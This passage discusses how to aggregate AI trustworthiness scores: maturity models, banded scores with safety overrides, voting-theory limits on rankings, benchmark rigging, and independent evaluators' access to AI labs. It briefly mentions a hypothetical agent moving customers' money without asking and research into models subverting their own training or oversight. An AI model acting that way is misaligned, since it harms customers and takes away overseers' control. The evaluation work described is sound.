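Other schemes mostly avoid a total score. Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness*, rate a system for a particular task from 1 to 4 on each of five dimensions. A system must meet every criterion for a level to reach it, so the weakest result sets the score within each dimension, but the five scores are not combined. The team tried the scheme on ChatGPT with GPT-4 for answering nuclear science questions, and on PhaseNet for detecting earthquake signals in Italian data.

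| Dimension | ChatGPT | PhaseNet |
|---|---|---|
| Performance characterisation | 2 | 3 |
| Bias and robustness | 2 | 1 |
| Transparency | 1 | 2 |
| Safety and security | 2 | 1 |
| Usability | 3 | 1 |

The performance level reflects how well people know the system's performance, not how good that performance is. PhaseNet gets a 3 because its developers had measured its performance on the target data and estimated the uncertainty. ChatGPT had done well on general science tests, but nobody had tested it systematically on nuclear questions. Adding up the columns would put ChatGPT ahead by 10 to 8, but the totals would mean little because the two systems do different jobs. An expert assigns the levels, and Steinmetz and colleagues accept that some of the criteria are subjective.

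Raza and colleagues report eight dimensions, converting each measurement to a band from 0 (unacceptable) to 4 (excellent). They prescribe no weights. Anyone who needs a summary may calculate a weighted average, but must declare and justify the weights before scoring. This rule is sensible because a bank, for example, could otherwise look at the scores and then choose weights that favour the cheaper system.

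The bands themselves contain value judgements. A system that succeeds 80% of the time gets a 4 on a measure of successes, where higher is better, but a 1 on a measure of failures, where its 20% is scored and lower is better. That may be right for the harms the bands were designed for, but it means the choice of what to count can move a system by three bands.

Some critical failures override the normal bands. If at least 20% of an agent's actions break a safety rule, its safety band is 0 and the assessors flag it as unsuitable for deployment. If the agent asks for confirmation before fewer than 80% of its high-impact or irreversible actions, its oversight band can't exceed 1.

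These overrides cap the score on only one dimension, so the average can stay high despite the failure. An agent that moved customers' money without asking in a quarter of cases could still average 3.6 out of 4 if its other seven bands were perfect. The bank would need to refuse any agent whose score was capped. It would probably want stricter limits too, since an agent that broke safety rules in 19% of its actions would not trigger the safety override. Raza and colleagues say their framework still needs testing in real deployments.

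### What voting theory shows about rankings

A buyer could try to avoid the problem of scales by using only the order in which each test ranks the systems. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare this to an election in which the systems are candidates and the tests are voters. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with at least three candidates, no rule for combining rankings into one consistent ranking can meet all of these conditions:

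- It works for any rankings the voters might submit.
- If every voter puts A above B, so does the result.
- No single voter always decides the result.
- Whether A finishes above B depends only on how the voters rank those two.

When a benchmark breaks one of these conditions, it is usually the last. Many benchmarks rank systems by how often each beats another on a test. Zhang and Hardt give an example that ranks three systems on nine tests, then adds a fourth system, D.

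| Number of tests | Order without D | Order with D |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

A and B tie with 10 wins each when D is left out. Adding D puts B ahead of A by 19 wins to 16, even though the order of A, B and C on each test stays the same. Deciding each pair by majority would avoid this, but here it gives no ranking, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

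Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to averages of scores, and adding a system to the comparison doesn't change the others' averages. But averages can change for another trivial reason, such as errors in a test's answer key. If someone replaced 60% of the answers in the performance test's key with random ones, X would still beat Y on that test, but by about 9 points instead of 23, and Y would have the higher overall average.

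Zhang and Hardt searched for the noise of this kind that would most disrupt seven benchmarks based on averages. The more a benchmark's tests disagreed about which models were best, the less stable its overall ranking was, with a correlation of 0.96. For eleven benchmarks based on rankings, where they added extra models instead, the correlation was 0.61. These are worst cases, so ordinary noise would disrupt the rankings less. A combined trust score is probably near the unstable end, because it deliberately mixes tests of quite different things.

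In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) reply that the theorem assumes any pattern of rankings could occur, while real measures often agree. They compared pairs of models by majority across several measures, using a set of tests covering 57 school and professional subjects. This produced a consistent ranking 94% of the time, against 67% for random rankings. The ranking was always consistent with three measures of accuracy, but only 81% of the time with one measure each of accuracy, speed and answer length.

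Their evidence therefore best supports combining several measures of one facet. They didn't test privacy or fairness. Where no consistent ranking exists, they recommend looking for a model that beats every other or, failing that, a shortlist whose members all beat every model outside it. That is useful advice, but majorities don't reflect the size of a gap, so X, which beats Y on three facets out of four, would still beat it if X's privacy score were zero.

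### Whether to publish a single score

Buyers and regulators have to make yes-or-no decisions, and most can't interpret an AUC or a privacy budget. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2025) criticises ethical guidelines for not quantifying trustworthiness, technical tools for measuring only parts of it, and self-assessment for being subjective. It proposes calculating trustworthiness by running PageRank, an algorithm built to rank web pages by the links between them, on a network of requirements and system components. Someone still has to decide what links to what, so the subjective judgement moves to that step.

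A published score also gives suppliers a target. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) analyses how the combined ranking can be manipulated by deliberately training on a benchmark's test data, which takes a different amount of effort for each test. Y's supplier needs 13 more points in total to overtake X, and has an incentive to gain them on the tests where that takes the least effort. The ranking also depends on whose weights are used. When Deniz and colleagues reweighted *aiXamine*, eight different models came first at least once.

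A combination of rules seems best for the bank. It can set minimum standards for the facets where good results on the others would not make up for a failure, and use a weighted average only to choose among the systems that pass. Publishing the whole profile as well would let a customer who cares more about privacy reach a different judgement.

Cresswell gives practitioners a procedure that fits this approach. Before development, they rank the facets for the intended use, with help from developers, users and the people the model will judge. They choose a measure for each facet, automate the tests where possible, and consider in advance which techniques might interfere with one another. Whenever they apply a technique to improve one facet, they measure its effect on all the others and use the ranking to settle any conflict. For example, if private training lowered the loan classifier's recall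 for group B, the bank would already have decided how large a drop it would accept. Cresswell doesn't claim that this solves the problem, and small side effects may be worth tolerating.

### Who supplies the evidence

A company that tests its own model has a reason to report good scores. Raza and colleagues propose that independent evaluators review every submission and re-run 2% of them. Outsiders can check a model's replies this way, but they can't see how the company trained the model or what the model does inside the company unless the company gives them access.

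Until recently, companies let outsiders evaluate their models on restrictive terms. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so the company lets outsiders examine the material and report their conclusions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto its findings. Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*,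 2026).

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR stated its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this and to list the kinds of important evidence it couldn't discuss. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered an exercise with four companies, said that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. The later subject was more commercially sensitive, which may explain the difference.

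OpenAI followed in November with narrower arrangements for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, set out in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own training or oversight, and may explain publicly what limited their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the scheme falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

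Access also doesn't guarantee independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, because METR has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies (which it discloses), and because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. The terms Anthropic announced a month later include no veto, which answers part of the complaint, but they don't give METR the powers of a bank regulator, which can compel a bank to hand over its records.

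A bank that reads a redacted report can't apply its own weights to the missing evidence, so its extrinsic trust in the model depends on how far it trusts METR's judgement. These evaluators also mostly look for dangers in how companies develop and use their most advanced models, so the bank will have to test for itself whether the assistant quotes the right early repayment fee and answers customers in groups A and B equally well.
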